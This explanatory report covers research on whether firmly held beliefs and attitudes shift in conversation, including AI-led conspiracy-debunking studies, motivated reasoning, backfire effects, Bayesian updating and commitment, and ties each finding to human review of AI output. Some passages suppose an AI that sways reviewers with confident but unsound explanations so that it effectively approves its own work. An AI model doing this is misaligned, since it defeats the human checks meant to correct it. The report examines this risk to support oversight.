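# Whether firmly held positions shift in conversation, and what this means for human checks on AI

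## What a firmly held position is and how researchers measure a change in it

Psychologists and political scientists have long studied how argument changes what people believe or favour. In many experiments, participants read or hear a single message. In a conversation, the other party can also answer their objections. In recent years that party has often been an AI system, which can hold thousands of conversations under instructions that the researchers write. These experiments test whether people change their minds on matters where they often say nothing could persuade them, and what persuades those who do.

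Whether firmly held positions shift in conversation matters for the control of AI, because developers rely on people to rate a model's answers, approve its actions and correct its mistakes, and they train later models on those ratings. A reviewer, in this report, is anyone whose judgement decides whether an AI's output passes, needs correcting or earns a reward. Review works only if good reasons, and nothing else, change the reviewer's mind. Suppose a reviewer thinks that a piece of code has a security flaw, the AI explains why the code is safe, and the reviewer drops the objection. The review worked if the explanation was sound, but if the reviewer gave way because it was long and confident, the AI has in effect approved its own work. A reviewer who never gives way is no better, because they will also reject correct work.

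### Belief, attitude, stated position, commitment

A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that a government agency covered up a crash. *Attitude Strength* (Petty, Siev and Briñol, 2023) describes attitudes as people's general evaluations, good or bad, of objects, issues and other people. Evidence bears directly on a belief, but bears on an attitude only through the beliefs and values behind it, so two people can agree on every fact about nuclear power and still disagree about building a reactor.

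A stated position is what a person says they believe or favour when asked, often as a number from 0 to 100. A commitment ties a person to a position through something they did earlier, such as signing a document, making a public statement or making a choice. If a councillor promised voters she would oppose a bypass but now privately thinks the town needs it, her belief has changed but her commitment and stated position have not. A stated position can also change while the belief stays the same, as when a man tired of arguing answers 40 but still believes 80.

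Researchers observe only the position a person states. When they report that a conversation changed people's minds, they mean that the number people gave to describe their position changed. They still have to argue that the belief changed too.

### What makes a position firm

Petty and colleagues report that a 1995 definition of strong attitudes as "durable and impactful" is widely accepted. A durable attitude persists over time and resists change. An impactful one influences other judgements, how people handle new information, and behaviour. If "strong" means "resists change", then strong attitudes resist change by definition, and no experiment could find otherwise. Researchers therefore measure strength before the conversation by some other property of the attitude, then see whose attitudes change.

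Four such properties matter most here. Extremity is the distance of a rating from the middle of the scale. Certainty is how sure the person feels. Importance is how much the issue matters to them. In *Just the Facts*, for example, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to rate its importance to their "personal beliefs or understanding of the world" from 0 to 8. Moral conviction is the sense that an attitude is based on right and wrong. In *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021) recommend measuring it with plain questions, such as how far a person's feelings on an issue are connected to their "core moral beliefs or convictions", with five possible answers from "not at all" to "very much".

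A position can be firm by some of these properties and not by others. Imagine a nurse who rates the claim that coffee is harmless at 97 out of 100. She is sure of it but would not care if it turned out to be false. She rates her support for legalising assisted dying at 60. She feels torn, but she has watched patients die, sees the question as a moral one, and cares about it more than almost any other. Her view on coffee is the firmer one by extremity and certainty, but it is hardly firm at all by importance and moral conviction.

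Researchers also cannot infer moral conviction from the topic. Skitka and colleagues point out that some people's views on abortion are preferences (they would like a safeguard against an unwanted pregnancy), others follow the doctrine of a religious community, and others express a conviction about right and wrong. Pooling 21 issues, they report a correlation of 0.50 between moral conviction and seeing one's own position as objectively true. They also warn against using importance or certainty as a stand-in for moral conviction, because those measures sometimes relate to other variables in the opposite direction from moral conviction. Petty and colleagues likewise think it best to treat the various properties as distinct. So "firm positions move less" is a separate claim for each measure, and it could be true for some measures and false for others.

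People can also feel more certain of an attitude without having thought harder about it. Petty and colleagues describe an experiment in which students read strong arguments for a new university internet policy and then took a quiz that the researchers had rigged to be very easy or very hard. The researchers told the students that their score reflected how much they had thought about the message. Those with the easy quiz believed they had thought harder, felt more certain of their attitudes and were readier to act on them, though the quiz had not affected how much they had thought. A reviewer who reports being sure of a verdict may therefore have looked no more closely than one who reports doubt.

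### The standard experiment

Most of the recent experiments share one design, and the second of the two studies by Costello and colleagues is a clear example.

1. Each participant described a conspiracy theory that they found convincing and gave their reasons. An AI model condensed this into one statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). The analysis kept only people who answered 50 or more.
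2. A random draw decided what came next. One group talked with an AI model that argued against the theory, using facts that bore on the reasons the person had given. Another group had a control conversation with the AI on an unrelated topic: firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. (A third group read a single message from the AI.)
3. Everyone rated the same statement again.
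4. Many experiments add a follow-up, in which the researchers ask for the rating once more after days or weeks. In an earlier experiment from 2024 the same team went back to participants after about 12 days, and 78% or so of each group answered.

Among the 336 people who talked about their theory, average confidence fell by 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9. Among the 203 in the control conversation, it fell by 1.4 points. The estimated effect of the argument is the difference between those two falls, about 13 points. Subtracting one from the other is justified because people were assigned to the conversations at random, so the groups should not differ on average in any other way.

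The control group is needed mainly to account for regression to the mean. Suppose a man's confidence in a theory varies evenly between 40 and 70, with an average of 55. If he can enter the study only on a day when he answers 50 or more, his entry answer will average 60. If researchers ask him again later, his answer will tend back toward 55, a fall of five points even if nobody has argued with him. Any study that selects people for high ratings will have a fall of this kind. The control group passed the same entry test, so its fall of 1.4 points shows that the effect was small here.

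Drop-out is harder to deal with because it can undo the random assignment. People who dislike hearing their theory attacked may leave, making those who remain look easier to persuade than the original group. In this study, 5.1% left the arguing conversation before the second rating, against 2.4% in the control group. When Costello and colleagues counted everyone who left as unchanged, the estimated effect was still 12.5 points. Even if all 18 people who left the arguing conversation had become 20 points more confident, the average fall in that group would have been nearly 13 points instead of 14.6. Drop-out of this size cannot explain the result, though it could in a study that lost a third of one group.

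Participants may also guess what the study is meant to show and lower their ratings to please the researcher, with no change of belief. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, reviewed the evidence, mainly for economists, and concluded that the likely impact of such behaviour is limited. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for it with more than 12,000 participants in repeats of five earlier designs, and argued that online survey experiments are robust to it. These findings are only partly reassuring, because an AI that spends several messages attacking someone's theory makes the study's purpose more obvious than most surveys do. A control group that chats about cats gets no such hint, so subtracting its change in ratings does not remove the problem.

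Another comparison by Costello and colleagues is a better guide to whether people changed their ratings out of politeness toward the researchers. In their first study, one version of the AI still called the theory false and tried to persuade people, but was told not to use evidence or reasoning. People who talked to this version could guess what the researchers wanted about as well as those who talked to the usual one. Their ratings fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 with the usual version. Politeness might account for some or all of the 3.8-point drop, but it is a poor explanation for the additional 7.1 points.

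Asking for a rating twice also distorts the result, mostly by making the measured change smaller. Someone who has just answered 80 may feel some pressure to stay near 80. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, measured this distortion in six well-known experiments with 13,163 American adults. They randomly assigned participants to give a rating only at the end or also at the start. In one experiment, some people learned that foreign aid takes about 1% of the federal budget. In one of the three samples, this raised support for aid by 11 points on a 100-point scale among people who answered once, and by 7 among people who answered twice. Across all the experiments and samples, the early rating shrank measured effects by about 20%. It also cut the statistical uncertainty roughly in half, so the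 researchers still recommend it for most purposes. None of their experiments involved a conversation, so the 20% may not apply exactly to conversations, but the design still seems more likely to understate persuasion than to invent it.

Jordan and colleagues also asked participants whether their view had changed since the start of the survey. Of those whose answer had changed, half said their view had not, and another 11% named the wrong direction. Some of these changes may have been slips on the scale. Even so, this result is a good reason to compare two ratings instead of asking people whether an argument swayed them. It is also a reason to be wary when a reviewer reports that an AI's explanation had no influence.

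The wording of the rated statement can also mislead researchers. If the statement reads "the agency covered up the crash, as the missing radar logs show", a participant who learns that the logs were never missing might lower the rating but still believe in the cover-up. Costello and colleagues checked for this by leaving participants' own evidence out of the statement for one group. Ratings in that group fell by 13.3 points, at least as much as with the usual wording, so participants' belief in the theory itself had weakened.

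### What an average conceals

The same average drop can result from very different changes. If ten people all begin at 80, the average falls by 12 points whether all ten drop to 68 or two drop to 20 and the other eight do not move. In the first case, all ten keep their position but are slightly less sure of it, while in the second, two people have changed sides.

The difference matters a great deal for a reviewer, whose verdict is usually yes or no. Suppose the rating is the reviewer's confidence that an AI's answer contains an error, and the reviewer rejects any answer rated above 50. The first pattern then changes no verdicts, and the second changes two in ten. It therefore helps to know how many people crossed the midpoint. In the second study by Costello and colleagues, 23.1% of those who started above 50 and talked about their theory ended below it, against 1.5% in the control group.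 It also helps to know how the spread of ratings changed, because it would have stayed the same if everyone had moved by the same amount. In the first study, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers scatter, rose from 15.6 before the usual conversation to 24.6 after it. Part of that rise is an artefact, since people had to start at 50 or above but could end anywhere, but it is consistent with some people moving a long way and many barely moving.

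Researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation to compare studies that used different scales. The 13 points equal 0.88 standard deviations, which is considered large in this field. But this figure depends on who took part. The study kept only believers, so the first ratings were similar, with a standard deviation of about 15. In a sample of the general public with a standard deviation of 30, the same 13 points would equal about 0.4 standard deviations. Percentage points are therefore safer for comparing studies that used the same scale.

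### How far a good reason should move someone

To call a person stubborn, or gullible, one needs some idea of how far they ought to have moved. For beliefs, Bayes' rule gives one standard. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so that 75% confidence is odds of 3 to 1. The University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* sets it out in this form:

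odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that a building firm bribed an official, and an audit finds the firm's accounts clean. If 30% of firms that pay bribes would pass such an audit, and 90% of firms that do not, a clean audit is three times as likely if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore one third, and everyone should divide their odds that the claim is true by three.

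| Confidence before | Odds before | Odds after | Confidence after | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 15 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 33 to 1 | about 97% | about 2 |

All three people have treated the evidence in the same way, but on a 0 to 100 scale the undecided person has moved 25 points and the convinced one has hardly moved. A small shift alone is therefore not a sign of bias. Someone at 99% needs evidence that is 99 times more likely if the claim is false than if it is true to reach 50%, and someone who answers 100% and means it literally can never move.

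The same arithmetic can be used to estimate, from a change in someone's rating, how strong they found the evidence. In the conspiracy study, the average rating fell from 80.5 to 65.9. One person's rating would fall that much if they took the AI's case to be about twice as likely if the theory were false as if it were true. This is only a rough reading, because an average of many people's ratings does not change in the same way as one person's odds, and few people mean their ratings as exact probabilities. But it suggests that people can lower their ratings by what sounds like a dramatic amount while finding the evidence only modestly strong.

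By this standard, a person is biased if they use the wrong likelihood ratio. Someone who wants the firm to be guilty may decide that a clean audit means little. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to suit the conclusion one wants. But a low opinion of the evidence can also be correct. For example, an AI told to defend an answer will defend it fluently whether the answer is right or wrong. If the defence would have been equally good either way, its likelihood ratio is 1, and it should not change a reviewer's confidence in the answer, however persuasive it sounds. The reviewer should instead give weight to evidence that the AI could not easily have supplied for a wrong answer, such as a calculation the reviewer can repeat.

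## Motivated reasoning and the view that people defend their convictions

Many psychologists think people routinely undervalue evidence against beliefs they care about, so argument does little to change a conviction. In the careful version of this view, people resist unwelcome evidence as far as they plausibly can, while in the dramatic version such evidence makes them believe more strongly than before. The careful version has held up much better in tests, although it is still hard to show that the resistance comes from people's wishes and not just their earlier beliefs.

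### People believe what they can justify

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people cannot believe something just because they want to. They look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they find one. But what they want to believe biases the search. For example, a student who wants to believe she will do well at university may remember her good marks more readily than her bad ones. Because each memory is accurate, she thinks her conclusion follows from the evidence, and does not notice that she would have remembered different marks if she had wanted a different conclusion.

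Kunda describes experiments in which researchers led some people to think that extraversion was desirable and others to think that introversion was. When the researchers asked for memories related to the trait, people who had come to favour introversion recalled more introverted episodes and recalled them faster. But extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait they had come to favour.

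This limit means that people should give way when they can find no adequate reply, so a conversation that changes a firm believer's mind does not refute Kunda's theory. The limit also makes the theory harder to test, because both resistance and change fit it unless researchers establish in advance how easily people could answer the argument.

People can also want to be right, whatever the answer turns out to be. In a simulated murder trial run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, participants who expected to justify their verdict were less biased toward the evidence they heard first. In such experiments, the expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the evidence. If the same holds for people reviewing an AI's answer, telling them that they will have to defend their verdict may not help once they have read the answer.

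### How people protect a belief

Biased assimilation means accepting evidence that fits one's view while finding fault with evidence that does not. The classic experiment is by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), and Guess and Coppock (2020) describe its design in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* The researchers picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of capital punishment from 151 Stanford undergraduates. Each student read about two invented studies, one showing that the death penalty deterred murder and one showing that it did not. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method produced which result, so that the quality of the method could not explain which result students favoured.

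The students first saw each result on its own, then the method, some criticisms and a rebuttal. They gave ratings from -8 to 8.

| Average rating | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well researchers conducted the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | -2.1 |
| How well researchers conducted the study that found none | -1.6 | -0.3 |
| Reported change in own support for the death penalty after both studies | +1.5 | -1.7 |

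The two groups had read the same evidence and said it had driven them further apart, an effect psychologists call attitude polarization. However, when the students had seen only the results of the study that found deterrence, even opponents reported a rise of 0.7 in their belief that the penalty deters. After reading the details and criticisms, they reported a fall of 1.0. Kunda takes this to mean that people accept unwelcome evidence unless they can refute it. But the researchers had given the students the objections, so the experiment could not show whether people would have found any themselves.

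Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, directly tested whether people defend their convictions. They ran two experiments, with 126 and 136 students, on affirmative action and gun control. They asked the students to be even-handed and told them they would have to explain the issue to others. In one task, the students rated four arguments for a policy and four against. Those who knew most about politics, and those who felt most strongly about the issue, mostly rated their own side's arguments as stronger. They also spent four to seven seconds longer on each opposing argument, an increase of 25 to 50%. In the second experiment, students wrote down their thoughts about some of the arguments. They had more thoughts about the opposing arguments, nearly all of them hostile.

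Another task tested whether students would seek out arguments from their own side. They could open eight of 16 hidden arguments, each labelled with its source, such as the National Rifle Association. Politically knowledgeable students chose arguments from their own side 70 to 75% of the time. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control opened about six arguments from their allies and two from the other side.

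Taber and Lodge criticised the 1979 experiment for asking people how much they had changed, which Jordan and colleagues found many people answer wrongly. Taber and Lodge instead compared answers from before and after, and still found polarization among students who knew or cared most. Among the most knowledgeable third of those who rated arguments about affirmative action, a one-point gap between two students beforehand corresponded to a gap of about 1.27 points afterwards.

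This is probably the best evidence that balanced arguments can drive people apart, but it has two weaknesses. No group answered twice without reading the arguments, so some of the change might have come from thinking about the issue or answering again. Taber and Lodge found polarization in the students whose judgements were most biased but not in those whose judgements were least biased, and they measured this bias during the same task. A student whose real view was more extreme than her first answer would tend to favour her own side's arguments and then give a more extreme second answer, even if the arguments had no effect on her. Other researchers have found less polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, called a genuine shift from a moderate position to an extreme one "a real but infrequent outcome" of reading mixed evidence.

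People may also defend a belief because their group holds it. Cohen (2003), in *Party over Policy*, argued that people judge a policy partly by how well it seems to fit the values they share with others, and that partisans who do not know their party's position may work it out from the policy's features. The legal scholar Dan Kahan has argued that defending a group's belief can even be rational in one sense, because one person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but they may lose standing among friends for holding it. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan explains that goals can influence slow, careful analysis as well as gut reactions, and that even expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. Expertise could therefore help a reviewer catch an AI's errors, but also explain away a correct answer they dislike.

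### The backfire effect

The dramatic version of the view owes much to Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010). In 2005 they gave 130 students a mock news story in which President Bush defended the Iraq war. For some students, the story also included a correction, which described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded. All the students then said whether they agreed that Iraq had such weapons but hid or destroyed them just before the troops arrived. Among the 97 students who were not conservative, 13% of those who read the correction agreed, compared with 22% of those who did not read it. Among the 33 conservatives, 64% of those who read the correction agreed, compared with 32% of those who did not.

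Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect. They suggested that people who argue hard enough against unwelcome information can end up with more reasons for their belief than they had before. But the study included so few conservatives that three or four different answers would have removed most of the gap. When they ran a simplified version with new students in 2006, the correction made conservatives more likely to accept that Iraq had no such weapons.

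The political scientists Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood then looked for backfire on a much larger scale. Poynter (2016) reported that they had shown 8,100 people corrections of politicians' claims on 36 topics and found backfire on only one, again the Iraqi weapons. Their published work covered 52 issues and more than 10,100 people, and they concluded that none of the corrections could trigger backfire.

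Nyhan, who discovered the backfire effect with Reifler, has since changed his emphasis. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he writes that the effect is extremely rare and that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. He and Reifler had found it in only two of their five experiments, but journalists described it as the normal response to facts. Nyhan still finds plenty of defensive reasoning, but after people accept a fact. They may blame someone else for it or say they distrust its source, leaving their opinion of a policy or politician unchanged. He also points out that corrections often don't reach the people who need them. Before the 2016 American election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

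### A comparison group for the 1979 experiment

Guess and Coppock repeated the 1979 capital punishment experiment with 118 people recruited online and found the same pattern. Supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.2 points higher than the other, opponents rated it 2.8 points lower, and each group said it had moved further toward its own side. They did not dispute these results, but they objected that everyone in the 1979 experiment had read the same mixture of evidence, which made it impossible to separate the effects of each kind.

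Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to read two studies that found deterrence, two that found the opposite, or a pair that included inconclusive results. The final sample was 686 people, according to the corrected count in the paper's *Errata*. Compared with reading two unfavourable studies, reading two favourable ones raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents. This pattern is called parallel updating. Two opposed groups respond to the same evidence by moving in the same direction by about the same amount, so the gap between them stays about as wide.

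Their attitudes to the death penalty itself moved less evenly. The same change in evidence raised support by 0.68 points among existing supporters but by 0.23 among opponents, which could be due to chance. An opponent can accept that executions deter murder and still think they are wrong.

The people in this experiment also did not resist unwelcome evidence more than welcome evidence. One additional study against deterrence lowered supporters' belief in it by 0.36 points, while one in favour raised it by only 0.12. Opponents moved 0.31 points in response to a study they would dislike and 0.20 in response to one they would like. A simple theory of wishful belief predicts the reverse. However, people near the end of a scale have little room to move further towards that end, and Bayes' rule also predicts small shifts in that direction.

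Guess and Coppock ran two other experiments. In one, 1,169 people watched videos about the minimum wage. Seeing two videos in favour of an increase, rather than one from each side, raised the minimum that opponents wanted by about $0.60 and the minimum that supporters wanted by about $1.40. In the other, 2,122 Americans read about gun laws shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Their views hardly moved, except that evidence against gun laws made supporters about seven percentage points less likely to favour stricter ones. Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 main estimates were in the direction of the evidence, although only 11 were statistically significant. These estimates are averages, so a few people could still have moved away from the evidence.

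### When sound reasoning looks like bias

A fair reasoner will often call a study poor and still move toward its conclusion. Suppose a reader thinks a research team is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or useless, meaning right half the time. She is 90% confident that a drug works, and the team reports that it does not. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in the drug should fall to 79%, and her confidence that the team is good should fall from 50% to about 26%. A second reader starts with the same view of the team but is only 10% confident in the drug. After the same report, he should be about 5% confident in the drug and 62% confident that the team is good. The two readers now disagree about the quality of the team, just as the Stanford students disagreed about the quality of the studies, but both have reasoned correctly and both have become less confident in the drug.

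The main objection to the research on motivated reasoning is that people on opposite sides of an issue differ in what they already believe and whom they trust, as well as in what they want to be true. If a claim conflicts with much of what someone knows, they have good reason to examine it for longer and look for mistakes. The extra seconds that Taber and Lodge recorded could therefore come from people's desires or from their prior beliefs and trust, as could a preference for reading sources one trusts.

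Differences in trust can even justify people in moving their beliefs in opposite directions. Suppose a newspaper denies that a minister took a bribe, and three readers each think it 60% likely that she did. They differ only in how often they think the newspaper gets such questions right, and each assumes it is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. For a reader who thinks it is right 80% of the time, a denial has a 20% chance of appearing if the minister is guilty and an 80% chance if she is innocent, so the likelihood ratio is 20/80, or 0.25.

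| How often the reader thinks the newspaper is right | Likelihood ratio of a denial | Belief in the bribe before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 | 60% | 27% |
| 50% | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 60% | 69% |

For a reader who thinks the newspaper is right only 40% of the time, a denial is evidence of guilt. This reader's response looks exactly like backfire. If a trusting reader starts at 30% and the distrustful reader at 70%, the denial should move them to about 10% and 78%.

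Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out more generally when two sound reasoners with opposing beliefs should both become more convinced after seeing the same data. In an earlier paper, *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, they found that this was "relatively common" among the models they considered. Researchers therefore cannot infer bias from polarization alone, though these results do not show whether real people reason as the models do.

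The arithmetic also shows how much distrust would be needed to explain a particular case. Nyhan and Reifler argued that distrust could not easily explain their result, because conservatives who distrusted the news agency should have ignored the correction. But only people who think the agency is right half the time should ignore it. If the percentages roughly reflect how confident people were, a rise from 32% to 64% needs a likelihood ratio of about 3.8, so conservatives would have had to think the agency was wrong about four times in five, which is hard to believe. In their 2006 experiments, Nyhan and Reifler also attributed the story to either the New York Times or Fox News, and found no detectable difference in how people responded to the correction. Extreme distrust is therefore a poor explanation for the 2005 result, and chance is a better one, given the small sample and the later failures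 to find the effect.

The Bayesian defence also does not cover changes in belief that people could have predicted. Take the distrustful reader who begins at 70%. The reader thinks there is a 54% chance that the newspaper will deny the bribe, which would raise their belief to 78%, and a 46% chance that it will confirm the bribe, which would lower their belief to 61%. These average out to 70%, where the reader started. Under standard Bayesian assumptions, nobody can expect that reading something will, on average, make them more convinced. The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that real polarization is often predictable, and so cannot be rational on those assumptions, whatever people's background beliefs or patterns of trust. Dorst then rejects the assumptions and defends predictable polarization as rational. Anyone who keeps them has a reason to suspect bias if a person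 can foresee that a balanced debate will leave them surer of their own side.

### Separating wishes from expectations

Kunda acknowledged that most research on how people evaluate scientific evidence does not separate motivation from prior belief. Smokers who doubted a report on the dangers of smoking, for example, may have thought smoking fairly safe before they read it. A better test compares people with similar beliefs but different stakes. In a 1987 experiment, Kunda gave men and women an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, who presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine but were not at risk according to the article, consumption made no such difference. It also made no difference among women when the article described the risk as minor.

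In a later experiment by Sherman and Kunda, some participants read that caffeine worsened a serious disease, and others read that it slowed the disease. Heavy caffeine consumers were harder to persuade that it was harmful, and light consumers were harder to persuade that it was helpful. Readers who found the study's conclusion threatening rated its methods as less sound, but they could still tell its stronger features from its weaker ones. A general dislike of caffeine research cannot explain this pattern, but beliefs about caffeine's effects might.

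Researchers can avoid the problem of earlier beliefs by assigning the motive at random, since those beliefs should then not differ between the groups. In one experiment that Kunda describes, people estimated the chance that a car was green. They usually ignored how common green cars were. Those who answered as if they were the green car company's lawyer used that information, and gave much lower estimates when green cars were rare. But playing a lawyer is not the same as having a conviction, and Kunda notes that the role may have made people think harder, not more selectively.

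Together, these experiments are reasonable evidence that a personal stake can make people harder to persuade, but they don't show that it makes people unable to change their minds when given evidence. The stake can also develop later. A reviewer checking an AI's code may not care at first whether the code is safe, but once she has told her colleagues that it is unsafe, she has a reason to want to be right.

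## How commitment holds a position in place and how it can move one

Psychologists have long argued that acts such as announcing a verdict to colleagues make a position harder to change, however weak the original reasons for it were. They have also argued that acts can change a position, because people who argue for a view they reject, or defend an answer they wrongly think they gave, may come to agree with it. The evidence for both ideas is uneven, and some of the most famous studies have held up badly.

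### What makes an act binding

Kiesler and Sakumura's *A Test of a Model for Commitment* (1966) defined commitment as "a binding of the individual to behavioral acts". In this account, an attitude becomes harder to change when it is tied to something the person has done. The experimenters paid people different amounts to do something that fitted their existing beliefs, then gave everyone a strong message arguing the opposite. As the theory predicted, those who were paid more resisted the message less. A large payment lets people explain what they did by the money rather than by their beliefs, which is harder to do when the payment is small.

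*Commitment and Consistency* (Isenberg and Brauer, 2022), a review of later research, reports that commitments are stronger when people make them publicly, actively and freely, and when they cannot undo them. For example, a reviewer might choose to reject an AI's answer and type her reason into a log that her colleagues can read, with no way to withdraw the entry. By all four standards, she is more committed than a reviewer who privately doubts the answer and lets an automatic rejection go through.

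The psychologist Robert Cialdini explains the effect by a principle of consistency. After people take a stand, they feel pressure to act in line with it, partly to preserve their self-image and partly to look reliable to others. Salespeople exploit this with the low-ball technique, in which they get a customer to agree to a cheap offer and then reveal the true cost. Isenberg and Brauer report that more people accept the true cost this way than when they hear it at the start. The final offer is the same in both cases, so the earlier agreement must make the difference.

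Most of this research measures what people do, such as whether they donate, vote or recycle, rather than what they believe. Katzev and Wang (1994), in *Can Commitment Change Behavior?*, concluded from laboratory and field studies that commitment can change behaviour, especially when the aim is to save resources. But a household that signs a pledge to recycle may keep it without thinking any better of recycling.

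Some of the behavioural findings are also fragile. In a 1987 experiment by Greenwald and colleagues, students were more likely to vote in a presidential election if researchers had asked them beforehand whether they expected to. Smith, Gerber and Orlich (2003) repeated the test with a much larger group of voters and found no clear effect.

### Sticking to a written answer

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) tested whether commitment helps people resist a group. In this classic experiment, 101 students were asked which of three lines matched another line in length. The task was easy, but on 24 of the 36 trials the other people in the room, who were working for the researchers, all gave the same wrong answer. In an anonymous version, students sat behind partitions and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a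 panel.

Some students wrote down their own answer before they learned what the others thought, either on an unsigned sheet they would throw away or on a signed sheet they would hand to the researcher. The table shows how often, on average, students went along with the wrong answer.

| What students did before learning the others' answers | Errors face to face | Errors when anonymous |
|---|---|---|
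| Wrote nothing | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Wrote an answer on an unsigned sheet | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Wrote an answer on a signed sheet | 2.52 | 1.38 |

Writing down an answer removed most of the group's influence. Better memory cannot fully explain this effect, because errors fell from 3.00 to 0.92 with the unsigned sheet even in the face-to-face trials where the lines stayed in view. The sheet may still have helped students remember what they had seen in the other half of the trials, where the researchers took the lines away before anyone answered.

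The experiment is less clear about whether a public commitment is stronger than a private one. Students with a signed sheet did no better than those with an unsigned one. However, another group wrote each answer on a pad and erased it after the trial, knowing nobody else would see it, and this reduced errors by less than the signed sheet did. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students with the unsigned sheet had treated it as public, even though the researchers had told them nobody would collect it.

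Researchers have repeated the basic conformity experiment many times. The textbook chapter *14.2 Effects of Others’ Examples and Opinions* reports that conformity declined somewhat in North America after the 1950s but remains considerable wherever researchers look for it. The figures on commitment are less certain because they come from only about a dozen students in each group. The drop is probably too large to be chance, but the exact numbers are unreliable.

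Commitment helped these students because the lines were easy to judge and their first answers were nearly always right. If they had written down a wrong answer, the same reluctance to abandon it could have kept them from correcting it. A reviewer who records her verdict before seeing the AI's verdict faces the same trade-off, because having recorded it may make her more resistant to good arguments as well as bad ones.

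### Putting more into a failing decision

Commitment can also lead people to put more money or effort into a decision that is going badly, which researchers call escalation of commitment. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play an executive with research money to invest. Some chose which of two divisions of a company would receive $10 million. Others learned that a different executive had already chosen. All then read how the chosen division had performed over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

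Students who had made the first choice themselves and then learned that it had gone badly gave that division about $13 million of the new money. The other three groups gave it between $8 million and $9.5 million on average. Staw concluded that people invest more in a failing decision to justify having made it.

This conclusion has a weakness. Students who chose a division presumably thought it was the better one, while many of those who learned of somebody else's choice would have picked the other. The two groups therefore differed in their beliefs as well as their actions, and the same problem arises in research on motivated reasoning. When Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) took account of people's initial preferences in *Preference-Based Escalation*, the effect of personal responsibility disappeared. People who had favoured an option without choosing it were about as willing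 to continue with it as people who had chosen it.

Later meta-analyses, which combine many experiments, leave little doubt that escalation happens. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, found that responsibility for the first decision was one of many conditions that encourage it. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2015), in *On the Sunk-Cost Effect in Economic Decision-Making*, found that people give weight to money and effort they cannot recover, although how much depends on the kind of decision. But a meta-analysis of experiments like Staw's has the same weakness as the experiments themselves. If the people responsible for the first decision also began with a higher opinion of the project, combining more such experiments measures the effect more precisely but does not show its cause.

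The distinction matters for a reviewer who approved an AI's plan and then sees early signs of failure. If she sticks with the plan because she still believes in it, better evidence should change her mind. If she sticks with it to justify her approval, she may need a way to reverse the decision without embarrassment, and handing it to a colleague might help. But a colleague who had also liked the plan could make the same mistake without having approved it.

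### The prophecy that failed

The most famous example of people staying committed to a belief after events contradicted it is a small group that believed in flying saucers. Dorothy Martin, a housewife from the Chicago area, predicted that a great flood would strike North America on 21 December 1954 and that aliens would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to be believers. Their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) describes what followed.

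In their account, the believers had made little effort to win converts and had mostly avoided reporters. When no aliens came, Martin announced that, according to a new message, God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. The members then contacted the press themselves. The psychologists concluded that people who have invested a great deal in a belief, and who have other believers around them, may try harder to spread it after it proves false.

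Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts or actions contradict one another. They can reduce it by changing one of the thoughts. A believer who cannot get back the job he gave up for a prophecy can find a reason why the prophecy was right after all.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with the researchers' notes, including recently unsealed papers of Festinger's. The notes contradict the claim that the group began recruiting in earnest only after the failure. Martin's most important followers were a doctor, Charles Laughead, and his wife Lillian. A magazine printed two of Charles Laughead's letters about the prophecy in September and October 1954, and the first announced a forthcoming book of Martin's teachings. Before the predicted date of the flood, Festinger and Schachter recorded a long and forceful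 attempt to convert five teenage boys.

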